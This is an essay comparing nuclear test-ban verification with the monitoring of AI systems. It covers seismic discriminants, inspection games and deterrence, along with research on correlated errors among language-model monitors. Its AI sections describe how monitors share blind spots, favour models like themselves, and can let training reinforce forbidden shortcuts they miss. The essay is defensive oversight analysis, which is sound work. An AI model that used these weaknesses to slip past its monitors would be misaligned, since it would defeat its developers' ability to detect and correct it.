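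The main objection is that the obstacles are not independent. A state is likely to do well on most of them if it has money, good engineers and decades of testing experience, and badly on most if it doesn't. The National Academies name Russia and China as the states most capable of hiding a test. The National Academy of Sciences conceded in 2002 that some of its ten questions clearly have the answer an evader wants, and that specialists confidently claim solutions to others. It replied that an evasion scheme has to work as a whole.

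If a single fact, such as whether the state has an experienced testing organisation, decides the outcome at all nine obstacles, a state that gets past one gets past them all. The chance of hiding one test then rises from 39 percent to 90 percent. The table shows this case and some milder ones. In every row, the average chance of overcoming each obstacle is 90 percent.

| Assumption | One test hidden | Five tests hidden |
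|---|---|---|
| Nine independent obstacles | 39% | 0.9% |
| Half of states overcome each obstacle with probability 0.99, the other half with 0.81 | 53% | 32% |
| Obstacles perfectly correlated, but each test a fresh gamble | 90% | 59% |
| Obstacles and tests all perfectly correlated | 90% | 90% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, and it weakens the argument about repetition the most. A modest difference in skill raises the average chance of hiding five tests from under 1 percent to 32 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the skilled states, which succeed 64 percent of the time and are also the most likely to try.

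Defenders of the argument reply that the sensors rest on different physics. *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) describes how the non-seismic ones work. Some stations filter the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that is particularly hard to contain and may take a week or two to reach them. Comparing radar satellite images from before and after a suspected test can reveal that the ground has sunk by a few millimetres.

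Muffling the seismic waves does not stop xenon from leaking. The National Academies' subcommittee thinks that muffling makes leaks far more likely in hard rock, because most of what testers learned about sealing ordinary explosions does not apply to explosions in cavities. Experienced testers have also failed to prevent leaks. According to Hafemeister, 90 percent of Soviet underground tests at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya between 1964 and 1988 leaked radioactive material, though the Soviet Union had less reason to prevent leaks than a state hiding a test would have. When North Korea tested a 0.6-kiloton device in 2006, seismometers on several continents detected the explosion, and xenon measurements then confirmed that it was nuclear.

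This reply is partly right. Because the detection methods rely on different physics, some problems, such as a noisy day at the seismic stations, don't affect them all, but others do. One organisation handles the digging, the sealing and the secrecy, so its competence affects the chance of overcoming every obstacle. A smaller explosion also shakes the ground less, makes less gas and moves the surface less, which makes all three effects harder to detect. The National Academies consider the very smallest nuclear tests essentially impossible to detect from a distance by any known technique, although they found no significant advantage for a state in testing below one ton. The argument from many obstacles is therefore strongest for an inexperienced state that needs several sizeable tests, and weakest for Russia or China if either wants a single small one.

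### Several monitors for one AI system

The parallel argument for AI is that a developer should use several different monitors. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of forbidden acts, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of forbidden acts get past both. A third such monitor would reduce this to 0.1 percent.

But most of these monitors are language models, which companies build in similar ways from similar data. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often such models make the same mistakes. They tested the models on exam questions, forecasts and judgements of short texts, not on catching a misbehaving AI system, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitoring.

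If two models are guessing and both get a four-option question wrong, they should pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 such questions and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time. In a separate set of 349 models answering mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

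In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A developer that replaces its monitors with better models may therefore improve each monitor while making the group less varied.

Some of this agreement arises because certain questions have wrong answers that nearly every model is prone to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair of models with the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, often because it was an attractive one. The cause of the agreement matters for studying why models resemble each other, but it makes little difference for monitoring,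 because an act that looks innocent to every model will get past all of them.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned these overlaps into a number. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent judges that the panel is worth is

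n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, the panel is worth all k judges, and if φ is 1, it is worth only one. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above about 2.6.

Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time by majority vote. The real panel was right 72 percent of the time, barely above its best member. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, but the items' difficulty explained only 7 percent of the shortfall. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

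Using models from different companies barely helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same company than between two from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors there either.

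A second monitor can still be worth having. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of forbidden acts and their misses have Kohli's average correlation, both miss

0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

That is less than half of what one monitor misses, though well short of the 1 percent that independence would give.

Majority voting is also a poor model of test-ban monitoring, where a single sensor can expose a test. In the Colombian law study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98 percent of questions, but the models voting together got only 84 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong on only 5.1 percent of items, so a rule that acted on any one objection would miss little. But at least one judge was wrong on 71 percent of items, so such a rule could also raise so many false alarms that the real violations would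 be hard to find.

A further problem, absent in seismology, is that an AI monitor may resemble the system it watches. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71 percent correct and a larger outside model 67 percent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41 percent and the larger 51 percent. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge that shares another model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right.

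Nine models reading the same text are more like nine seismometers in one valley than like a seismometer and a gas sensor. Three monitors that separately read actions, reasoning text and activations would be closer to the seismometer and gas sensor, though each input has its own limits. Kohli's figures don't show whether such monitors would fail together. They might, because the watched model produces all three inputs, and one change in its training could alter all of them.

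People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, although the comparison favors people because the human majority also defined the right answers. Human reviewers could add some of the independence that informants add to test-ban monitoring. But they could read only a tiny share of what AI agents do, and if models selected what they read, the errors the models share would also limit what the reviewers could catch.

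## The view that monitoring need only make serious cheating a bad bet

A monitor can miss many violations and still be adequate if the ones it misses are too small to matter and the risk of detection deters the rest. Arms-control officials call this standard effective verification. It requires a monitor to catch violations big enough to affect a country's security, in time for the other side to respond.

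Applying the standard takes a technical judgement about how likely a network is to detect and identify an explosion of a given yield, and a political judgement about whether that likelihood is good enough. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's former research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, separates the two. The political judgement depends on how much someone values the treaty, fears a violation and expects one, so people who agree on the technical judgement can still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable.

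The agency compared a treaty to a rule that keeps two countries on opposite banks of a frozen river. The thinness of the ice stands for the chance of detection, the depth of the water for the consequences of being caught, and what lies on the far bank for the gain from cheating. If the water is deep and there is little to gain on the far bank, even fairly thick ice will discourage a crossing. But each country has to guess how the other sees the risk and the reward, and a country unsure of its guess may insist on a higher chance of detection than it needs.

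Political judgements about how good monitoring must be can also shift. When the United States negotiated the 150-kiloton limit in 1974, it accepted seismic estimates that might be wrong by a factor of two. By 1988 the accepted factor was 1.3, which an on-site measuring method called CORRTEX could achieve. Many people suspected that officials had chosen the new standard to fit the new method.

The same debate showed how easily people mistake a margin of error for an opportunity to cheat. In 1987 a Defense Department official, Robert Barker, told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a real yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would produce an estimate of 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance that three such tests would all do so was about 1 in 64,000.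 Random error could just as easily make a 300-kiloton test look like 450.

A cheater can exploit an error only if it is systematic, meaning that it shifts every estimate the same way, and the shift is in the cheater's favour. The difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan rock worked against the Soviet Union. An analyst who applied the Nevada line without correction would estimate a compliant 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at about 470 kilotons, based on the two lines that Richards and Zavales give. Setting off explosions of known yield at each test site would remove most of this error.

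### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that a state gains b from an undetected violation, suffers a net loss of c if the monitor catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the probability of detection is p, cheating brings the state on average

(1 − p)b − pc,

which is negative when

p > b / (b + c).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition as an upper limit on the miss rate. The monitor needs a better than even chance of detection if the loss equals the gain, but only a chance above 10 percent if the loss is nine times the gain.

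The American proposal of 1960 for a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75 included a quota of inspections, probably 30 percent of the events that seismologists could not identify. Richards and Zavales report that those who proposed it thought this would be enough to deter cheating. With p at 0.3, they were right only if the loss was more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the gain. The loss is the penalty minus anything the cheater keeps. A state caught testing still has its measurements, and if these are worth as much as they would have been in secret, the penalty must be more than about 3.3 times the gain.

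The calculation assumes that the test appears among the unidentified events, that inspectors choose events at random, and that they always find proof. If they found proof only half the time, the loss would have to be 5.7 times the gain. But real inspectors would inspect the most suspicious events first, which would raise the chance of detection.

We can also use the condition to compare this quota with Kennedy's and Khrushchev's later offers. When they made those offers, American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union above the 1960 threshold.

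| Offer | Share of unidentified events inspected | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960: about 20 a year | 30% | 2.3 |
| Kennedy: 8 to 10 a year | 53% to 100% | 0.9 to 0 |
| Khrushchev: 2 or 3 a year | 13% to 30% | 6.5 to 2.3 |

Khrushchev's offer covered at best the same share of events as the American proposal of 1960. That proposal's quota of 20 inspections implied about 67 unidentified Soviet events a year, and better seismology had since removed most of them from the count. Washington had halved the number of inspections it wanted but was now asking to inspect a larger share of the events. The comparison overstates the share that both later offers covered, because by 1962 the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold, and a ban on all tests would have added many smaller unidentified events.

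A state that needs several tests is easier to deter. If it gains nothing until it has completed three undetected tests, and each has a 30 percent chance of detection, the monitor has a 66 percent chance of catching at least one. The state is then deterred if it would lose about half as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding.

A test ban could meet the deterrence condition for every test that its monitoring network can detect and still permit a good deal of secret progress through tests that the network misses. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the network then proposed could detect explosions down to between 1.5 and 3 kilotons in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, and between 10 and 20 kilotons in loose sediment. Nitze said smaller tests would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important technical principles of weapons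 development.

### Why both sides leave things to chance

An inspector with a quota also has to decide when to use it. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, and gave seismic events under a test ban as an example. This was an early inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may deliberately break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a first phase of such work, from about 1961 to 1968, that concentrated on a nuclear test ban.

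The simplest version has two suspicious events and one inspection. The state can disguise a test as either event, and it knows whether the inspector has already used the inspection. If the inspector always visited the same event, the state would test at the other one. A predictable state would be easy to catch, so both sides have to choose at random.

According to the formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector should visit the first event with probability 1/3 if the state gains 1 unit from an undetected test and loses 1 unit from a detected one. The state then does equally well on average whether it tests at the first event or waits. Testing at the first event brings 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting also brings 1/3, because there is a one-third chance that the inspector will have no inspection left for the second event.

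The inspector can improve on this result by announcing the odds of an inspection. Suppose that the inspector's side loses 1 unit from an undetected test and half a unit from a detected one, because even a detected violation damages the treaty. If neither side can commit in advance, the state tests at the first event with probability 2/3, and the chance that it tests at some point is 78 percent. If the inspector instead publicly commits to a one-third chance of visiting the first event, and decides with a roulette wheel that the state can check, then in theory the state complies at the first event and tests at the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection. The chance of a test falls to 33 percent, although the inspector inspects as often as before.

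The commitment works because the roulette wheel takes the choice away from the inspector. Otherwise, an inspector who expected the state to behave at the first event would rather save the inspection, and a state that knew this would test. With the wheel, the state is still indifferent between testing and waiting, but the inspector could make waiting strictly better by raising the odds of a visit very slightly. Von Stengel traces the idea to the mathematician Michael Maschler in 1966. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, consider such leadership a natural fit for inspection. This makes sense because an inspector can announce a policy openly, while a state can hardly announce that it plans to cheat.

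False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest state faces a false accusation with probability α, and each one costs it f, the condition that Avenhaus gives becomes, in the notation used above,

p > (b + αf) / (b + c).

False alarms also make the inspector less willing to inspect. If a state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop, and the state could then cheat. In theory, a credible announcement by the inspector solves this problem too. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) reach a similar result for inspections spread over time in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*.

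The theory can fail if people can see a random check coming, because checks then deter them much less. This may have happened with ticket checks on Munich's public transport, which Avenhaus modelled as an inspection game. In his model, the best share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and the fines then exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich was checking about the right share, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

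### What happens after detection

None of this deters anyone unless detection leads to a loss. Fred Iklé, a RAND researcher who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this objection during the test-ban talks. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not stop a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He put the point as a question, "after detection—what?", in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

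*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's distinction between restorative measures, which put the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, and punitive measures, which go further. A violator that expects only restoration can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence condition, c is then 0 and b/(b + c) is 1. Even if the monitor never missed a test, the violator would be no worse off for trying, so better sensors cannot make up for the lack of a penalty.

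Punishing a violation also has drawbacks for the country that does it. Iklé thought that an injured country might not want to endanger other long-term policies over a past violation, and he expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". To deter cheating, a country had to show that it would pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race. North Korea is an extreme case of detection failing to deter. It never signed the comprehensive treaty, and it carried out and announced six tests although it could be sure that the world would notice.

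By 2001 there was some reason to be less gloomy, since many treaties had bodies to deal with violations. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci also said sanctions had played an important part in North Korea's nuclear concessions of the 1990s. But Roberts also points out that when many countries belong to a treaty, a given violation threatens only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. Governments may also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Arguing is easiest when the evidence is thin, as in the dispute over whether China tested at Lop Nor in 2020.

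Severe penalties are also in tension with a high chance of detection. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if the Soviet Union had carried out 20 tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, a monitor whose estimates could be off by a factor of two would have had a 92 percent chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more. Punishing every estimate above the limit would therefore punish honest states. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Governments will also want stronger proof before imposing a harsher penalty, which makes it less likely that a real violation will be punished. Raising the penalty, c, can therefore lower the p that matters to the cheater, which is the chance that a violation leads to any penalty.

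### Whether an AI system can be deterred

Deterrence works on a party that foresees consequences and wants to avoid them. Governments generally do, but it is much less clear that AI systems do. An agent that breaks a rule because its training rewarded similar behaviour may not be weighing any risk. Even an AI system that did plan ahead might not be deterred by the threat of replacement if it expected its developer to replace it within months whatever it did.

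The deterrence condition can still apply during training, even if the model does not fear being caught. If a model earns b points for a forbidden shortcut that its monitor misses and loses c points for one that the monitor catches, training should make the shortcut rarer when its average score is negative and more common when it is positive. The average is negative when the detection rate exceeds b/(b + c), the same threshold as before, but each kind of shortcut must now meet the condition separately. For example, if b is 1 and c is 3, a shortcut that the monitor catches 95 percent of the time scores −2.8 on average, while one that it catches 10 percent of the time scores +0.6. Training would then discourage the first and encourage the second, so the second could become more common even if the monitor's average detection rate were high.

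Unlike a treaty inspector, a developer can also respond to catching one copy of a model by restricting, retraining or withdrawing all of them, so monitoring is useful even if it deters nothing. If each violation has an independent chance p of detection, an average of (1 − p)/p violations succeed before the first detection, or 2.3 at a 30 percent detection rate and 99 at 1 percent. With thousands of copies at work, even a weak monitor should catch a violation fairly soon.

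The weak point is the assumption of independence, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. A monitor that misses a violation by one copy may miss the same violation by all the others. When the monitor does catch a violation, the developer also has to find its cause, because retraining might remove only the behaviour that the monitor caught.

Iklé's question also applies to developers. They can respond more easily than governments can, since a model has no military or diplomatic power. But withdrawing a popular product costs money and helps competitors, and a company can use an ambiguous alarm as an excuse to wait. Like the inspector, a developer could commit itself in advance, for example by publishing which findings would make it suspend a model. This would make it harder for the company to talk itself out of acting, though it would do little to deter the model.

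### Small misses and grave acts

The test-ban standard accepts that some small tests will be missed, partly because the most serious violations tend to be the easiest to detect. Other things being equal, a weapons designer learns more from a larger explosion, which also shakes the ground more. A secret test also does little immediate damage because the tester still has to turn the results into weapons, which gives other countries time to respond.

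There is no such guarantee with AI systems. A command that destroys a company's records can be as short as one that deletes a temporary file, and it may finish before anyone reads the alarm. Rare acts can also account for most of the total harm. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 minor violations a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of attempting something that would do 10 million units. A monitor that misses 10 percent of both kinds lets through an average of 100 units of minor harm and 1,000 units of grave harm a year. Most of the expected harm comes from the rare attempts, even though the company could go for centuries without a disaster.

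People who would tolerate small misses can reasonably reply that a monitor set to catch every minor violation will overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms, because forbidden acts are rare. The reviewers might then overlook grave violations. Many serious harms also take a long series of steps, as a weapons programme does, and each step gives the monitor another chance to detect them. A developer often knows in advance which actions could be disastrous, and can set a much lower alarm threshold for them, deny most agents the access needed to take them, or require a person's approval first.

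This reply is convincing when harm builds up slowly or the developer can undo it. It is weaker when a single quick act could do irreversible damage, and weakest when nobody has recognised that act as dangerous. A penalty or a corrected model would then come too late, so the developer needs a safeguard that blocks the act.

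## Whether an explosion can be made to look like an earthquake

An evader can defeat a detector outright if it can change the feature the detector measures and still get what it wants from the forbidden act. A nuclear tester would have to make an underground explosion send out seismic waves like those of an earthquake. How feasible this is depends on the discriminant, the feature used to tell explosions from earthquakes. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report, describes how seismologists apply several discriminants in turn, starting with the ones that rule out the most events. Some discriminants can only show that an event was an earthquake, while others can also show that it was an explosion.

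### Location and depth

Many earthquakes happen where nobody could set off a nuclear explosion. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002), about 70 percent occur under the ocean. An explosion in the water would make sound waves that underwater microphones can pick up thousands of kilometres away, so a seabed event without such a sound is almost certainly an earthquake. The exception would be a device in a hole drilled into the ocean floor, which the academy thinks is too difficult to be a concern in most areas. Location was especially useful for monitoring the Soviet Union, because only about 183 of its roughly 550 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more happened on land.

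Many of the remaining events are too deep to be explosions. Earthquakes occur as deep as 700 km, but by 1988 no country had tested a nuclear device deeper than about 2.5 km, and hardly anyone had drilled a hole deeper than 10 km. To estimate depth, analysts look for the combination of place, depth and starting time that best fits the arrival times of P-waves at four or more stations. They can also use the echo from waves that travel up from the source, bounce off the surface and follow the first P-wave to distant stations. If the source is 15 km deep and P-waves travel through the rock at 6 km a second, the echo travels about 30 km further and arrives about 5 seconds later. For an explosion 1 km deep, the delay is only about a third of a second, so the echo blends into the first wave.

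Depth can in principle separate earthquakes from explosions as well for small events as for large ones, but it is hard to measure. Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explain that a deep event and a slightly earlier shallow one can produce nearly the same arrival times at distant stations, and that analysts have found echoes harder to pick out than they expected. The treaty's data centre therefore screened an event out only if it was confident that the depth was over 10 km, even after allowing as much as 20 km for errors in its model of the Earth. This test screened out only about 15 percent of events.

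A depth estimate can be badly wrong even when nobody has disguised the explosion. In December 1961 the United States exploded 3 kilotons about 350 metres underground in a New Mexico salt deposit, in a test called Gnome. Richards and Zavales report that the seismic estimate of its depth was about 130 km, which would have led seismologists to identify it as an earthquake. The estimate was wrong because seismologists had not realised how much the speed of waves in the Earth's crust varies from region to region. They can correct for this, but only where they have recordings of events at known positions.

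A tester can choose the region but cannot bury a bomb 15 km deep. If it tests on land where shallow earthquakes are common, location and depth will not show whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake, and the monitor will need a discriminant based on the seismic waves themselves.

### The direction of first motion

In 1958, experts accepted only one such discriminant, first motion, which tests whether the ground first moved up or down at each station. It relies on an earthquake squeezing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so that its P-waves leave in four lobes that alternately push and pull.

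A clear downward movement at one station shows that the event was an earthquake. But upward movements can't prove an explosion, however many stations record them, because there might have been downward movements where there were no stations. A monitor therefore needs readings from many directions. In Geneva, the physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter proposed that at least five stations should observe the first motion. They calculated that, under this rule, identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The head of the Soviet delegation indicated that his country would not accept such a network, and the experts settled on the much smaller British design.

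Even that design assumed that analysts could usually read the first motion, but often they can't, because a P-wave tends to grow gradually out of the background noise. An analyst who misses the first half-swing will see the second, which goes the other way. After American underground tests in October 1958, US seismologists raised the minimum required size of the first motion from twice the noise to three times. The United States then told the Soviet Union that the network would identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kilotons or more, instead of 5.

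Western experts also worried about tampering. The Soviet delegation argued that existing earthquake stations would be enough to monitor underground tests, but a potential violator's own staff would run many of them. At most stations, switching a few wires would make an upward movement appear on the recording as a downward one. Since a single downward reading could clear an event of suspicion, Western experts refused to rely on stations run by the country they were watching.

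This fear was reasonable because identification depended entirely on the sign of the first motion. Switching the wires turns the recording upside down but does not change the relative strength of the waves, so it would not affect the discriminants that replaced first motion. A permanently rewired station would also record distant earthquakes upside down, and comparison with other stations would expose this. In the modern network, each station's data include information that shows whether anyone has tampered with the sensor or the data.

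Some earthquakes naturally look like explosions. AWE (2025), Britain's nuclear weapons organisation, lists shallow thrust earthquakes, in which one block of rock rides up over another, among the problems in identifying events. The waves that reach distant stations leave the source steeply downwards, and in a thrust earthquake these can all be directions in which the source pushes outwards. Nearly every station then records an upward first motion, as it would from an explosion. Such earthquakes cause false alarms rather than missed explosions, but they are another reason seismologists now use first motion mainly for occasional problem events.

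### Surface waves against body waves

The most successful replacement used more than P-waves. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that underground explosions produce weak surface waves relative to their body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Earthquakes put more of their energy into long, slow waves because they break a large area of rock over some time, while an explosion is small and sudden.

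Analysts calculate two magnitudes for the same event, each corrected for distance. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from P-waves that take about one second per cycle. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from surface waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger, so its Ms is 0.8 or 0.9 higher. The gap can be much wider. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would be expected to have an Ms of about 6.1, which means surface waves about 160 times larger. According to Hafemeister, the data centre considers an event explosion-like if mb − Ms is greater than 1.

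The method worked well for larger events. In the 1983 study, 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more were plainly earthquakes because of their depth or distance out to sea, and the method identified all the others. Richards and Zavales conclude that this would apparently have been good enough for the ban above magnitude 4.75 that the United States proposed in 1960, although the network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia. But seismologists developed the method too late to affect the negotiations that ended in 1963.

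Below about magnitude 4, surface waves are usually too weak to measure at great distances. An explosion's surface waves are also weaker than those of an earthquake with the same mb, and so harder to detect above the noise. The method is therefore better at confirming that a small event is an earthquake than at identifying a small explosion. If an analyst sees no surface waves, the event may be an explosion, or noise may be hiding the surface waves of an earthquake.

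The comparison can also fail when both magnitudes are easy to measure. Some explosions at the Nevada Test Site fell between the explosion and earthquake groups. North Korea's first three announced tests had higher surface-wave magnitudes than other explosions with a similar mb, which made them look more like earthquakes. A conference paper, *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015), cites them as evidence that the physical basis of the method is not fully understood. North Korea had no obvious reason to disguise tests it announced. A more likely cause is the local rock or the way the explosions broke it, which could produce misses even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

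### P-waves against S-waves

An earthquake's P-waves start out only about 20 percent as strong as its S-waves, while an ideal explosion would make only P-waves. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had studied quarry blasts, noticed that recordings of nuclear explosions often had a strong P-wave and no S-wave, which he called the "lonesome P". Many other explosions, however, did produce S-waves. Theory had also predicted that explosions would make hardly any waves that shake the ground from side to side, but by the early 1960s seismologists had found that some made quite strong ones. After that, they gave little weight to any theoretical way of telling explosions from earthquakes until it had passed demanding tests on real ones.

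The idea became much more reliable when seismologists applied it to faster vibrations, recorded within about 2,000 km of the event. An analyst filters the recording to keep, for example, only vibrations of 2 to 4 cycles a second (hertz), then divides the amplitude of the P-waves by that of the S-waves. The analyst must also correct this P/S ratio for the path the waves took, because rock weakens the two kinds of wave by different amounts. Above about 2 hertz, explosions usually have clearly higher P/S ratios than earthquakes.

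Hafemeister compares North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, with an earthquake of December 2004, using recordings from a station at Mudanjiang in north-east China. The test produced strong P-waves and weak S-waves, while the earthquake's P-waves were weak. Both events had a magnitude of about 4, and the test was 373 km from the station and the earthquake 342 km, so neither size nor distance can explain much of the difference. Between 1 and 15 hertz, the test's P/S ratio was clearly that of an explosion. A two-ton chemical explosion recorded at the same station in 1998 had the same pattern, though at magnitude 1.9 its waves were more than 100 times smaller.

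In *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (2018), Walter, Dodge and colleagues extended the comparison to all six North Korean tests. At the same station, every test had a higher P/S ratio between 2 and 4 hertz than the region's earthquakes. One version of the ratio did not depend on magnitude, even though the last test was about ten times the size of the next largest. Eight and a half minutes after that test, the ground apparently collapsed into the cavity the explosion had made. The collapse had an earthquake-like P/S ratio, but its S-waves contained so little high-frequency energy that the researchers could tell it apart from both earthquakes and explosions.

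Six explosions at one site cannot establish how well the method works elsewhere. The method failed to identify some Soviet tests that were unusually deep for their size. North Korea probably buried some of its tests unusually deep too, but the method worked there. Walter and colleagues can't fully explain the difference because seismologists don't yet have a reliable model of how explosions make S-waves. Early results from chemical explosions in Nevada suggest that some S-waves come from slippage along existing cracks and others from P-waves that scatter in uneven rock near the source.

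### What an evader can change

Some of these discriminants depend more closely than others on how an event releases its energy. A nuclear explosion releases its energy almost instantly in a small space and pushes the surrounding rock outward. To produce an earthquake's waves, a tester would have to make large blocks of rock slide past each other. The weak surface waves and high P/S ratio both result from how the explosion releases its energy, so a tester cannot simply remove them and still have the explosion it wants.

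Other features, such as place and time, only accompany the event. Analysts might be suspicious of a shock in a region without earthquakes, or suspect a mine blast because similar shocks always come during working hours. Such clues are useful for identifying natural earthquakes but weaker against an evader, who can choose another place or time. Even a feature rooted in the physics of the source, such as first motion, can be vulnerable if the monitor reduces it to a single sign and lets the watched party control the instrument.

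Depth has nothing to do with how a bomb releases energy, but a tester still cannot fake the depth of a deep earthquake, because nobody can dig that far down. A feature's value to the monitor depends on how hard it is for the evader to change, and a close connection to the source is one common reason that a feature is hard to change.

Mining companies usually break rock with a series of charges, often more than a hundred, set a few metres apart and fired with short delays between them. This spreads the source out in space and time, so its waves look somewhat like those of a small earthquake, though recordings at 30 to 50 hertz may still reveal the pattern of delays. A single nuclear device cannot be spread out this way because it releases all its energy at one point.

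A tester might instead try to hide an explosion's seismic waves among those of a real earthquake. The National Academy of Sciences says that this idea deserved serious consideration when monitors relied mainly on distant stations. The tester would have to keep a device ready for months, recognise a suitable earthquake and set off the explosion within minutes. Stations in the region would probably still record the test, because waves from a distant earthquake do not reliably mask those from a nearby explosion.

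The geological exceptions are a more serious problem for the monitor. Recordings depend on the rock around the source and along the path as well as on the source itself, which is why Gnome seemed deep and why the surface waves from North Korea's tests were unusually strong. But to exploit such an exception, a tester would have to know in advance that it would occur, and a trial explosion to find out could itself be detected.

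### Smaller, but still an explosion

Muffling an explosion does not make it look like an earthquake. Suppose an unmuffled test would have an mb of 4.9 and an Ms of 3.7, and a cavity reduces both kinds of wave 70-fold, about the most that anyone has achieved. Both magnitudes then fall by 1.85, to an mb of 3.05 and an Ms of 1.85. The difference is still 1.2, so the test still looks like an explosion to anyone who can measure both. However, surface waves of magnitude 1.85 are far too weak for distant stations to record.

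The evader gains mainly by lowering the test's seismic magnitude to a range where other seismic events are more common and the monitor has less to measure. The table shows how quickly the number of earthquakes grows as magnitude falls, using the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for Soviet land areas. The yields for magnitudes 4 and above come from the Kazakhstan line, and the others are the National Academy of Sciences' approximate values.

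| Magnitude | Earthquakes a year at or above it on Soviet land | Unmuffled explosion in hard rock |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 67 | 1,200 tons |
| 4.0 | 183 | 250 tons |
| 3.5 | 500 | 100 tons |
| 3.0 | 1,400 | 30 tons |
| 2.5 | 4,000 | 10 tons |

Many seismic events can go unidentified even when an evader has little chance of success. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify 90 percent of Soviet events of magnitude 4 or more, which would leave about 18 earthquakes a year on land unidentified. But a tester could not choose which events went unidentified, and a given event at that level would have only about a one-in-ten chance of escaping identification.

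### How low the discriminants hold

Evasion is more plausible at very small magnitudes, because fewer stations record the event and noise and local geology affect each measurement more. *Investigating Seismic Source Discrimination at Local and Near-Regional Distances*, a study of small events in the United Kingdom, notes that stations detect them only within about 400 km, and that analysts often cannot use depth or the comparison of surface and body waves to tell explosions from earthquakes.

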